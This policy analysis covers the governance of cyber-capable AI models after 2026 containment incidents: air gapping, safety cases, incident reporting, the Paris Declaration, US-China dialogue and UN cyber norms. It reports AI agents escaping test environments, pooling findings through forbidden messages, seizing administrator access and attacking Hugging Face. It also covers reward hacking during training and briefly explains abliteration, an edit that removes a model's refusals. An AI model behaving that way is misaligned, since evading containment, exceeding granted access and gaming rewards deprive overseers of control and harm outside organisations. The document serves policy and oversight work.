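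The scientists want organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models to adopt "high-assurance containment systems" immediately, starting by air gapping the models (isolating them from outside networks). They also want governments and experts to set up an international body that would develop standards for safely giving models more access, including to the internet, and record containment failures. Organisations would have to report these failures to the body, and the reports would eventually become public.

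The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" named in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), not this letter. It is a statement by 22 political leaders, published on 21 September, three weeks before the scientists' letter. The leaders ask for shared reporting of serious incidents and suggest exploring an international institution, but they do not ask anyone to disconnect a model. They mention models that got around testing safeguards, but mainly ask companies for more testing before deployment and say nothing specific about how to keep the tests themselves safe. The nine companies that signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, alongside nine governments, went further on this point. They promised to be able to shut down models they control, "including during training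 and internal use".

Air gapping would probably have prevented the Anthropic breaches, since those models reached real companies over a connection that should not have existed. Whether it would have worked at OpenAI depends on the definition. dpa-AFX describes an air gap as physical or logical isolation, and a logical gap can be just a software restriction. OpenAI had restricted its agents' internet access in software, but the agents could still reach a shared internal system that was online. A developer could repeat that arrangement and claim to follow the norm. The standard should therefore rule out any route to the internet, including through other systems in the company.

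Developers also need to separate test runs from one another and from the systems that the company depends on. Isolation from the internet would not have protected OpenAI from its own agents, which turned back to the company's internal networks between 13 and 19 July and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Separating the runs from one another would have made it harder for agents on different tasks to pool what they found. OpenAI thinks this pooling made them far more capable than any one agent alone.

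Under such isolation, developers must copy in all the software a task needs, and they cannot test how a model behaves on the live internet. This seems acceptable for much cyber testing, because AISI's ranges already use simulated networks. Deciding when to begin isolation is harder. OpenAI's agents first broke the rules during training, so a developer that waits for a finished model's test scores would isolate it too late. It would be safer to isolate any new model that its developer expects to match or exceed one already past a cyber threshold.

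Customers want deployed models to work online, so no developer will keep a commercial model disconnected for long. The scientists accept this and propose air gaps only as an initial default, until an international body has standards for less strict containment. If governments never create that body, each company will decide when the initial period ends. Support for new institutions is uncertain. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

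### Were the incidents engineering failures?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. His view partly overlaps with the letter's. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter as describing some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that better procedures could have prevented.

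LeCun's view fits the Anthropic and Meta cases well, because someone set up the test incorrectly and a routine check should have caught the mistake. It fits OpenAI's case less well. OpenAI's infrastructure had serious weaknesses, but the agents found new ways out as soon as the company repaired it. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training had rewarded some of the cheating, a problem known as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. Those rewards may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the cyber tests.

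A badly designed reward is arguably an engineering failure too. If so, LeCun could be right about every case, but developers would need to fix how they train models as well as how they configure networks. They might have to monitor cheating throughout training and stop rewarding it. They could also give agents an acceptable way to abandon a task, since OpenAI's agents rarely gave up even when a task appeared impossible.

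If LeCun is right in the narrower sense, the argument for containment norms becomes stronger. Checklists and shared records of past mistakes are good at preventing ordinary engineering failures, and a company can adopt both without believing that AI threatens humanity. His view weakens the argument for slowing training, because a company could fix its test environments and carry on. The OpenAI case suggests that this would not be enough. Containment should still come first because it works regardless of why a model tries to get out, but a more capable model will be better at finding the flaws that remain.

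### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's September proposal addresses training more directly. It would require a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under particular conditions. Operators of offshore oil platforms in Britain, for example, have to prepare one for the regulator. Whoever prepares one must show why the activity should be safe and cannot simply point to the absence of known problems.

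Before it restarted its largest training run in August, OpenAI used smaller-scale training and tests to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

A safety case could have changed what happened between May and July. It would have had to claim that agents in the restricted environments could not reach the internet or contact one another, and by 26 May both claims were false. The team that noticed could have compared what it saw with a written claim, and would have had a clear reason to tell whoever had approved the run. After the July outage, OpenAI would also have had to explain what the agents had been doing before it resumed testing. A safety case only works this way if the company stops the run when one of the claims fails.

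Safety cases cannot account for unknown flaws, and the agents exploited several. Evidence that a model is well behaved is also weak, as OpenAI found when its long-running model failed in ways its tests had missed. A convincing case would therefore show that isolation and monitoring would stop the model even if it tried to escape. Staff could check this by having experts or another model attack the training environment before the run begins.

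The proposal is much weaker if the developer is the only judge. A paused run leaves expensive computers idle and lets competitors catch up, so managers have a strong incentive to accept a weak argument for continuing. An outside reviewer with access to the evidence would help. This could be one of the evaluators that some companies have agreed to embed in their offices. The reviewer would need the power to delay a run or the right to publish an objection.

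### Reporting containment failures

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents although they had no general duty to do so. The scientists want mandatory reporting, while the Paris signatories committed to reporting and early warning only in general terms, without deadlines. In the US Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu and Moran have also proposed a bill that would require companies to be able to suspend or shut down their models in an emergency.

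Seven days is reasonable for a first report to a government but too long to wait before warning a victim, since a malicious package can spread within hours. Hugging Face had to respond to its intrusion without knowing the source. Under a norm, developers should warn affected organisations as soon as they know whom to warn, even if the cause is still unclear. The norm should also specify whose knowledge starts the reporting period. OpenAI would have met a seven-day deadline counted from the July alert, but not one counted from when its staff saw signs in May.

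Aviation offers a useful model for incident reporting. In the United States, aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident. The board investigates the cause and publishes its findings but does not punish anyone. People can report less serious events to a separate, confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for those who promptly report their own unintentional violations. A similar system for AI could have collected early warnings like the unauthorised messages in May, and engineers at other companies might then have checked their own training environments before July.

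Publishing the cause of an accident also helps regulators write rules. MeriTalk reports that a letter urged the White House to use an investigation of the OpenAI breach this way, by adding to the June order a rules-based process for assessing advanced AI systems.

The comparison has limits because a plane crash is hard to hide, whereas a developer may be the only one able to discover what its model did. A duty to report would therefore penalise companies that search their records, as Anthropic did, relative to those that don't. To avoid this, a norm should require developers to keep complete logs of high-risk runs and search them regularly. Reports could remain confidential until the affected companies have fixed the flaws, as in coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

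Early reports will also contain mistakes. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several updates to OpenAI's account. The company added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and later clarified that Astra was not involved and that incidents at AISI and Irregular were separate. Dubach argues that such changes are not a failure of public reporting if the company dates and explains them. A reporting system should not penalize companies for corrections, because those that fear being wrong will otherwise wait until an investigation is complete, and OpenAI's full technical report took another five weeks.

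## What have states proposed to one another?

On 9 November 2026, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, convened about fifty political leaders, company executives and researchers to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Many joined by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the meeting as a continuation of talks between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration. Governments and companies signed the same non-binding text, which contains promises for both.

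### What the Paris signatories promised

Some of the promises name an act that an observer could look for, while others only state an aim.

| Subject | What the signatories agreed | Act or aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | To build a common framework for testing models and managing risks, including cyber misuse | Aim, with no deadline |
| Publication | To publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Observable act |
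| Safety standards | To comply strictly with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Observable only where such standards exist |
| Disclosure | Developers will disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | Observable act |
| Outside testing | Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Aim |
| Shutdown | Developers will install mechanisms to stop models they control | Observable act, but only from inside the company |
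| Open weights | Developers acknowledge the risk from removed safeguards | Aim |
| Internal governance | Developers will work on clear responsibilities and independent oversight | Aim |
| Liability | Governments recognise the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | Aim |
| Incidents | All parties will share information and develop early warning | Aim, with no deadline |
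| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure and confidential channels | Observable act |

A common evaluation framework would be useful, because developers' published cyber tests share few benchmarks. The signatories want it to draw on an existing international network of government testing bodies. But they did not choose any tests or set a date, so no signatory can yet be said to have broken this promise. They may also disagree on how much should be common. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

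The promise to publish findings is firmer, although each signatory decides which findings are too sensitive to publish. With a cyber-capable model, the most informative result may be a working attack that nobody should release. A signatory could still report how often the model succeeded, how much computing power it used and whether its safeguards were on. Developers have no deadline for disclosing a model's capabilities. A company could wait until after release, or leave out a model it uses only internally.

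The clause on independent evaluation requires very little. It contains the word "appropriate" twice and requires evaluations to be consistent with existing arrangements, so a developer that already chooses its own testers and decides when to invite them could continue to do so.

The shutdown promise is the most specific one for developers, and it covers training and internal use. An inspector could ask a company to stop a running model, time the shutdown and check that no agents were still active. But the promise covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes downloaded or stolen copies. It also does not specify what should trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July because nobody at OpenAI had recognised what they were doing, a problem that a better shutdown mechanism would not have fixed.

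On open weights, the signatories name a technique called abliteration. A user compares a model's internal activity on requests it refuses and on harmless ones to find a pattern linked to refusal, then edits the weights to suppress that pattern. The model keeps most of its abilities but refuses far less often. Developers acknowledged this danger and the value of open models for research, but they did not promise to take the observable step of testing whether a model's safeguards survive such editing before they publish it. Hugging Face, which signed, could also have promised to label or restrict altered versions of the most cyber-capable models it hosts.

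The incident clause covers serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and "material precursor signals of serious harm". The last category could have included the forbidden messages that an OpenAI team noticed in May, well before the attack. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing such information and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Governments made a clearer promise to whistleblowers, since an employee can easily check whether a confidential channel exists.

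### Who signed, and who did not

Early reports counted six signatory states, but the list that Government.nl published on 10 November has nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also includes nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

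The official copies also differ on verification. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy list it among the areas where participants agreed that results were urgent, but the Canadian copy omits the word from the same sentence. The difference has little practical effect, because none of the commitments includes a method for verifying compliance.

The United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. China did not sign either. Germany and Italy are also missing, so only four of the seven G7 members signed. Among companies, BetaKit notes the absence of Google and Meta, and the lists also lack xAI, Amazon and every major Chinese developer. *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a German press report, raises the question of whether Macron was bypassing the EU, since the list of participants included no official EU representatives.

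Whether states and companies sign depends on the occasion as well as the content. France did not join political leaders' September call for control of frontier models, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, but cited that call as groundwork for its own declaration. Google, Meta and China's Z.ai were absent from Paris, but all three had joined the Seoul commitments in 2024, so their absence does not show that they reject international promises in general.

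The US government did not sign, which weakens the promises of the American companies that did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft agreed to comply with standards set or recognised by the competent national authorities, which for them are mainly in Washington. But the US government made no commitment in Paris to set such standards, and its own testing framework is secret. It also has not promised the whistleblower channels that would matter most to these companies' employees.

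### Does the declaration lack teeth?

In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the French AI safety centre CeSIA criticised the declaration for lacking enforcement power, and that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The French presidency gave no timetable or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews.

In September 2025, CeSIA helped coordinate the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose more than 200 signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never be allowed to do. InfoCom's *Παγκόσμια συμμαχία απαιτεί δεσμευτικά όρια για την αποτροπή κινδύνων από την ΤΝ* (2025) lists the uncontrolled release of malicious cyber agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure among the proposed prohibitions. The signatories welcomed companies' voluntary commitments but considered them insufficient. The Paris Call, issued less than two months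 before their deadline, contained no such prohibition.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, supported what the declaration asks for but doubted it would work without regulators to follow it up. His reason, he told Global News, was that "it hasn't worked before" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

Macron had already partly answered these objections in an interview published on the day of the meeting, in which he said he was helping to begin the regulation of frontier AI. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reports that he planned to promote European rules and press the Americans, Canadians and others to adopt similar ones. He was speaking mainly about protecting children, but a weak declaration on cyber-capable models may also be a useful start if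 binding rules follow.

The missing limits are a more serious weakness than the missing sanctions. No voluntary norm has formal sanctions, but breaking a specific one can still be embarrassing. The Paris signatories cited the Seoul commitments as groundwork but did not repeat the promise to hold back models with intolerable risks. The Paris text goes further on shutdown and internal use, but a developer that disclosed a model's dangers and could turn it off could still release it without breaking any of the text's clear promises.

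### The G7 and the Security Council

The G7 process, which led from the Évian meeting to Paris, has so far produced more discussion than rules. It also produced the idea of a technology stability board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators use that board to share warnings, agree on recommendations and review one another's progress, but it cannot force a country to act.

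A similar board for technology could collect reports of AI incidents, compare national test results and publish which governments had acted on its advice. It would suit fast-changing models better than a treaty, because members could revise their recommendations without having to ratify them again. But the financial board relies on regulators that already have legal power over banks. Few governments have comparable power over AI developers, so a technology board's recommendations could reach companies only as requests. The Paris signatories did not create such a board.

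On 23 September, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council, according to the Associated Press. The Paris signatories later listed the meeting among the efforts that had prepared the way for cooperation, but did not mention any decision from it. The council has an advantage over Paris and the G7 because the United States and China are both permanent members, but either can veto a resolution. Detailed rules on state hacking are more likely to come up in the UN's Global Mechanism, a permanent forum on cybersecurity.

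Britain's G20 presidency next year could bring in governments that did not sign in Paris, since the G20 includes the United States and China. It may be harder for more governments to agree on anything more specific.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The first official US-China dialogue on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the Americans focused on misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticised American restrictions on their AI industry. Some on the American side complained that China had sent mostly diplomats and general policy officials, who did not seriously discuss the risks of the most advanced models.

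Mythos Preview gave both governments a reason to resume their dialogue. They promised to do so in May, and in September they also agreed on a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. These arrangements let officials talk, but they do not commit either country to test, restrict or delay a model.

The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank. The bank would see an intrusion from American servers, and Beijing might reasonably suspect an American intelligence agency. A quick warning through the channel could help the bank end the intrusion and could make retaliation less likely.

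But a government could also blame a runaway model for an attack it had ordered. A warning would be more believable if it came before the victim complained and included the stolen credentials, the addresses the agents used and the programs they left behind. The victim could check these details without inspecting the model. Geopolitechs notes that international reporting of nuclear accidents grew out of the Chernobyl disaster. An AI incident is harder for outsiders to detect than a radioactive cloud, so the channel would depend more on the sender's honesty.

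### What a narrower bargain could contain

*Before parity*, a China Books Review essay written shortly before the May summit, proposes a limited understanding between the United States and China. It argues that the United States should use its lead to shape norms before China catches up, while making cooperation conditional on Chinese conduct. Each government would have reasons both to accept and to refuse the essay's main proposals.

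| Promise | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Do not attack civilian infrastructure | Would gain protection against Chinese intruders, but might want to keep military options | Would gain the same protection, but might see the demand as an accusation |
| Give defenders time to catch up when a model passes a threshold above the state of the art | Could set the rule while it leads, but would bear the cost first | Would benefit from patches to shared software, but American firms would get the model earlier |
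| Keep the most dangerous abilities from non-state groups | Would stop criminals from turning to Chinese models, but might have to restrict its own open models | Would face fewer criminals, but its open models win it influence abroad |
| Let important Chinese firms have their code tested with Mythos | Could obtain restraint in return, but would help a rival strengthen its systems | Would find flaws sooner, but would expose its code to an American company |

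The waiting period is the most original of these proposals. The United States would adopt as a principle the kind of head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders, and China would promise to do the same if one of its models took the lead. The essay does not specify how long the delay should last or who would decide when a model had crossed the threshold.

The threshold also has a gap because it lies above the current state of the art and so applies only to a model clearly ahead of all others. A Chinese open-weight model that matched a restricted American one would not cross the threshold, even though publishing the model would give anyone the same abilities. A better rule would compare a new model with what the public can already use. China would then have to delay some open models, and the United States would have to accept the same rule for its own.

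Under the essay's plan for Mythos, Anthropic's engineers would run the tests themselves and limit how much the Chinese firms could use the model. These conditions protect the model but do little to reassure the firms. Their code would pass through a company subject to American law, and any flaws the company found could be valuable to American intelligence. China could also lose access suddenly, as Anthropic's foreign users did in June. Early warning of flaws in shared software would at least not require the firms to hand over their code.

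The essay would also link deeper cooperation to "measurable shifts" in China's cyber conduct. This is understandable, given that Chinese state-sponsored operators have used Claude for espionage. But China would have to change first, and the United States would not have to make any similar change to its own hacking. Beijing would probably see this as a demand for concessions. A reciprocal promise about particular targets, such as hospitals or power grids, would be easier to defend in both capitals.

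Geopolitechs gives three reasons why Washington might want a bargain. Reviews before release would slow American developers relative to Chinese ones unless both faced similar checks. Controls on powerful models would fail if criminals could get equivalent models from China. The two governments might also want limits on using AI for cyberwarfare or attacks on civilian infrastructure. The first reason has weakened since May, because the American review is voluntary and lasts at most 30 days, but the second has strengthened as Chinese open models have improved.

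Chinese experts have several reasons for caution. According to Geopolitechs, the most important is a lack of trust, since Washington is asking for cooperation on safety while restricting China's access to advanced chips. Some Chinese observers think the United States negotiates when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. They might therefore read an offer to talk about cyber-capable models as a sign that China should wait and negotiate as an equal. *Before parity* partly supports this view, because it predicts no credible talks on governance and control until China has comparable models.

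China might also refuse inspection. Outsiders would learn most from a model's weights, code and training data, but Chinese experts fear that joint tests could become a way to spy on their companies. Promises would be difficult to check without such access, so a first agreement would be more realistic if it covered conduct the other side can see, such as when a company publishes a model's weights or whether an affected country receives a warning.

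The United States might not keep an agreement either, since Congress or a later president could abandon it. Some Chinese analysts fear that Washington would then use China's disclosures as evidence against it. A short agreement with parallel steps would reduce this risk. Each government could, for example, ask its developers to observe the same waiting period for six months, and renew the arrangement only if the other had done so.

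Earlier agreements give some hope, but not much. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both sides could agree without inspections because neither had much reason to want AI to make that decision. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their companies. Reported intrusions fell for a time, but American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. A ban on using AI models for espionage would be even less likely to hold, since both governments spy and value the results.

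The United States and China are more likely to reach an understanding about runaway agents and criminal use, because neither government gains from an attack it did not order. American experts in unofficial talks have suggested starting with shared methods for testing models and managing agents' permissions, which would not require either side to hand over a model. China may still hesitate to make even a modest deal with the United States alone. It favours negotiations through the United Nations, where it has presented itself as a voice for developing countries, and an exclusive deal between the two leading AI powers could damage that position.

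## Do the existing UN cyber norms already cover these models?

In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 countries agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how governments should behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by them. None of the norms mentions AI. They apply well to a government that attacks another country with an AI model, less well to the spread of such models, and hardly at all to the companies that build them. Governments disagree about whether to address these gaps by interpreting the existing norms, adding new ones or negotiating a treaty.

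### The eleven norms

The norms carry the letters they had in the 2015 report. All are addressed to states.

| Norm | What states should do |
|---|---|
| a | Cooperate to make the use of information technology more stable and secure |
| b | Consider all relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker |
| c | Not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts |
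| d | Exchange information and help one another prosecute criminal and terrorist use |
| e | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
| f | Not conduct or knowingly support activity that damages critical infrastructure in breach of international law |
| g | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| h | Respond to requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack |
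| i | Take reasonable steps to secure supply chains, and seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions |
| j | Encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share remedies |
| k | Not attack other states' emergency response teams or use their own teams for attacks |

A later group of experts added guidance on each norm in 2021. For cyber-capable models, the most important norms are (c), (f), (g), (i) and (j).

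Norm (c) covers only internationally wrongful acts that the host state knows about. An internationally wrongful act is a breach of a state's obligations under international law, so an ordinary crime does not qualify unless a state is responsible for it. Under the 2021 guidance, a host state that learns of such an act, perhaps from the victim, should take reasonable and feasible steps to stop it. It does not have to monitor everything on its networks.

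Governments disagree about whether binding law contains the same duty, known as due diligence. Japan says it does. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* agrees but argues that nobody has ever applied it. The article's main example is the fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020. States will probably struggle to enforce this duty against software in a data centre if they do not enforce it against criminals in large, well-known compounds.

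Norm (f) restricts attacks on critical infrastructure. It covers only activity that breaches international law and intentionally damages such infrastructure or otherwise impairs the services it provides to the public. Under norm (g), states should protect their own critical infrastructure. Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical.

The first part of norm (i) concerns the integrity of products, so that users can trust what they buy. Under the second, states should seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and techniques, but the norm does not define "malicious". Norm (j) supports coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but it sets no deadline and does not clearly require a government to report the flaws its own agencies find. These gaps matter more now that an agency such as the NSA may test a model that finds such flaws in large numbers.

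### A state uses a model to attack a power grid

If a government's hackers used a model to black out part of another country in peacetime, norm (f) would apply without any new interpretation, because it makes no difference whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. The norm would also apply to a government that knowingly gave a criminal gang the model for this purpose. During a war, the law of armed conflict determines whether a power grid is a lawful target, and the use of AI does not change that.

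An autonomous agent makes intention harder to judge. A government might send one to steal documents from a ministry, and the agent might disable a power station's controls along the way. The government would not have intended that damage, but it would have chosen to release an agent whose behaviour it could not predict. The International Committee of the Red Cross warned the UN in July 2026 that using AI in cyber operations risks indiscriminate attacks and uncontrolled escalation. States could agree to read norm (f) as covering damage that an attacker should have foreseen. Otherwise a government could escape blame by claiming that its agent had exceeded its instructions.

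The model may also run in a third country. The Chinese state-backed operators who used Claude in 2025 relied on an American company's service. If another government used such a service to attack a grid, then under norm (c) the state hosting the computers should act once it knew, for example by asking the company to close the accounts. This assumes that using a model remotely counts as using the territory where it runs, which seems reasonable because the computers there carry out part of the attack. But under norm (c) the company is not expected to look for such misuse beforehand.

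Under norm (g), the victim country should protect its own grid, which may require a model as capable as the attacker's. The norm does not entitle the country to such a model. A country outside the American access programmes would have the same responsibility as a country inside them but weaker tools to meet it.

### A company publishes weights that criminals use

In the second case, a company publishes a model's weights, and criminals in another country use their own copy to extort money from a hospital in a third. Under norm (d), all three governments should help one another investigate. Norm (c) mainly concerns the country where the criminals operate. On a strict reading it does not apply, because a private gang's extortion is not an internationally wrongful act. Switzerland and Ukraine interpret it more broadly, and both told the UN in July that the due diligence principle matters for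 ransomware and that states should not shelter the gangs.

Neither interpretation of norm (c) affects the country where the developer published the model, because the attack never passes through that country. Norm (i) is the relevant rule there, and its effect depends on whether an open-weight model is a "malicious tool". A model that mostly repairs software is not malicious in the way a ransomware kit is. If the norm covered every tool that could help an attacker, it would also cover the scanners and debuggers that defenders need. But a copy retrained for attacks, with its refusals removed, would fit the wording quite well.

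States could interpret norm (i) according to a model's effects instead of its purpose. They would then have to take reasonable steps whenever publishing a model would add substantially to what criminals can already do. These steps might include asking the developer to test the model first and give defenders a head start. States have not agreed to this interpretation, which would be new. As written, norm (i) is compatible with the American framework's exemption for open models, with Z.ai's two-week delay, and probably with no delay at all.

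The first part of norm (i) applies more clearly to the danger of concealed behaviour in a model. A developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, could make a model insert flaws into code for certain users, for example. The norm explicitly covers harmful hidden functions. In its 2025 final report, an earlier UN working group also noted the need to protect AI systems and their training data, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations.

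### A company's model breaks into a foreign firm during a test

The norms fit the third case worst. No government ordered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI did not know about it at the time. Norm (f) covers only what states do or knowingly support. Norm (c) requires both a wrongful act for which a state is responsible and a host government that knows about it, and neither condition was met. A government that later learned of such an attack and did nothing would violate the spirit of norm (c), but arguably not its wording.

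Two other norms could limit the consequences. If the victim ran critical infrastructure, its government could ask the host state for help under norm (h), and the host state should respond. Under norm (b), the victim's government should consider all the evidence before it blames anyone, and it should now also consider whether an agent escaped from a test. Governments can ask each other about this quickly through the UN's directory of national contact points.

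If agents escaped from a state body such as AISI, rather than from a company, and disabled a hospital abroad, the state itself would have conducted the activity. It would still be unclear whether the damage was intentional, but the government could not argue that norm (f) does not apply because someone else had done it.

None of the eleven UN norms recommends that developers isolate their tests, monitor their agents, keep logs or warn victims. The 2021 guidance encourages companies to help make technology more secure, but lets governments decide how. A state could therefore follow all eleven norms even if its companies tested models without any of these precautions.

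### What governments said in July 2026

The main forum for settling these questions is the UN's permanent Global Mechanism, which replaced a series of temporary groups. It held its first substantive plenary session in New York from 20 to 24 July. The debate on norms took place on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. No speaker in the debate mentioned the incident.

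The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a set of automatic transcripts, records a wide range of views. The table combines governments' remarks on norms with their remarks on AI, some of which were made in a separate debate on threats.

| Government | On norms | On AI |
|---|---|---|
| China | Develop new ones | Wants AI's effect on cybersecurity to be the first subject, with a "barrier" for frontier models |
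| Iran | Negotiate new ones alongside work on the old | Made no proposal on frontier models, but wants norms on private companies' accountability |
| Morocco | Keep the list open to additions | Gave AI as one reason |
| Thailand | Open to additions for emerging threats | Warned that new rules should not exclude countries from technology |
| Brazil | Room for both, if states agree by consensus | Argued that the norms have lasted because they concern actions, not particular technologies |
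| Japan | Implement the existing ones first | Called AI-assisted attacks urgent, and noted that models also help defenders |
| Netherlands | Implement them and report on progress | Warned that AI can help find and exploit zero-days |
| Greece | Supported the EU's focus on implementation | Expected frontier capabilities to become widely available soon |
| Switzerland | Implement them before writing more | Wanted to discuss AI attacks on infrastructure and manipulation of AI systems |
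| New Zealand | Implement the existing ones | Wanted the forum to study AI's effects on cybersecurity without duplicating other UN talks |
| United States | Implement them, with no treaty | Did not discuss AI in its statement on threats |

The transcripts contain errors. The delegate who said the list should not be "set in stone" is identified as Bangladesh's, although the chair had called on Morocco. The word "barrier" in China's statement came through an interpreter and then speech recognition, and it could mean safeguards in the models or limits on who may use them. Safeguards would also affect China's own open models, while a reference to access limits could be a complaint about American restrictions or an endorsement of similar ones.

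Most speakers, including the EU, South Korea and the Pacific Islands Forum, wanted to implement the existing norms first. Several of these speakers, such as Kiribati and the Philippines, left room for new norms later.

### The case for keeping to the existing norms

Brazil's point about actions and technologies is a strong argument for the existing norms. A norm against damaging power grids applies whether the attacker uses a worm, a stolen password or an AI agent. A norm written for the models of 2026 might soon be out of date, because models' cyber abilities can change within months and the Global Mechanism has one plenary session a year. A 2025 report by the Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit, also supports relying on the existing norms and sets out a method for deciding whether a new framework is needed.

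Small states have practical reasons to avoid new negotiations, and a new norm on frontier models would do little for a country that cannot yet respond to ordinary ransomware. Kiribati told the plenary that it lacks the delegations and experts for an open-ended renegotiation and was still identifying its critical infrastructure for the first time. Botswana considers the eleven norms sufficient and thinks developing countries' lack of technical capacity matters more than the argument over old and new norms.

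Several governments argue that states cannot identify gaps in the norms until they have tried to implement them. Singapore said that only states with the capacity to implement the norms will be able to identify the gaps, and Vanuatu summed up its position as "observance, not expansion". This argument is persuasive for norm (c), which states have barely tested in practice, but much less so for developers' tests, because the text already shows that no norm covers them.

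This view also assumes that someone chooses each attack, so that rules for the people who choose are enough, and that governments control the most dangerous tools or can find out who does. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face undermined both assumptions, because nobody had ordered it and even OpenAI did not know about it at first.

Supporters of the existing norms can reply that governments can regulate their own companies. Before the plenary, the EU published an account of the laws and institutions it uses to implement the norms. Canada described a new law that requires certain finance, telecoms and energy companies to report incidents within 72 hours. A state could impose similar duties on AI developers and present them as its way of following norms (c) and (i).

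This would work well in a country that wanted to regulate. But another country could do nothing and still claim to follow the norms, because they do not specify what developers should do. Implementation also depends on more than skills and money. *From launch to delivery*, an analysis by the European think tank interface, attributes the delays partly to persistent disagreements and rising geopolitical tension, which training programmes will not resolve.

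### The case for new norms or a treaty

Csernatoni and Pawlak argued in *When AI Agents Attack*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in July 2026, that the existing framework has gaps. The clearest is that it sets no expectations for private developers. A new one-sentence norm could fill this gap by asking states to ensure that companies under their jurisdiction contain cyber-capable models and promptly warn anyone those models harm. Like the other norms, it would be addressed to governments, but a government whose companies had no such duties could not claim to follow it.

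The governments that most want new rules for companies are mainly worried about technology companies' role in other states' military and intelligence operations. At the plenary, Russia named the "militarisation of the private sector" as a threat, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's report *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026). Russia accused large technology companies of presenting themselves as neutral while working for their home countries' armed forces and intelligence services. Iran complained about the use of Starlink and of Cisco and HP products in operations against it. A norm based on these complaints would address companies' loyalties and might do nothing to keep a model inside its test environment.

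Russia also wants the rules to be legally binding. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account of the session, reports that the Russian delegation particularly emphasized this. Cuba called voluntary norms an intermediate step and cited the annual rise in cyberattacks as proof that they are not enough. It also objected that the experts who wrote the norms did not represent all states, although the General Assembly has since endorsed their work.

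The rise in attacks shows that the norms are not working well, but not that a treaty would work better. Ukraine reminded the plenary that Russia violates the UN Charter even though it is binding. The United States argued that a binding agreement is impossible while some members attack others. The EU added that binding law already applies in cyberspace, for example when a state uses ransomware to interfere coercively in another's affairs.

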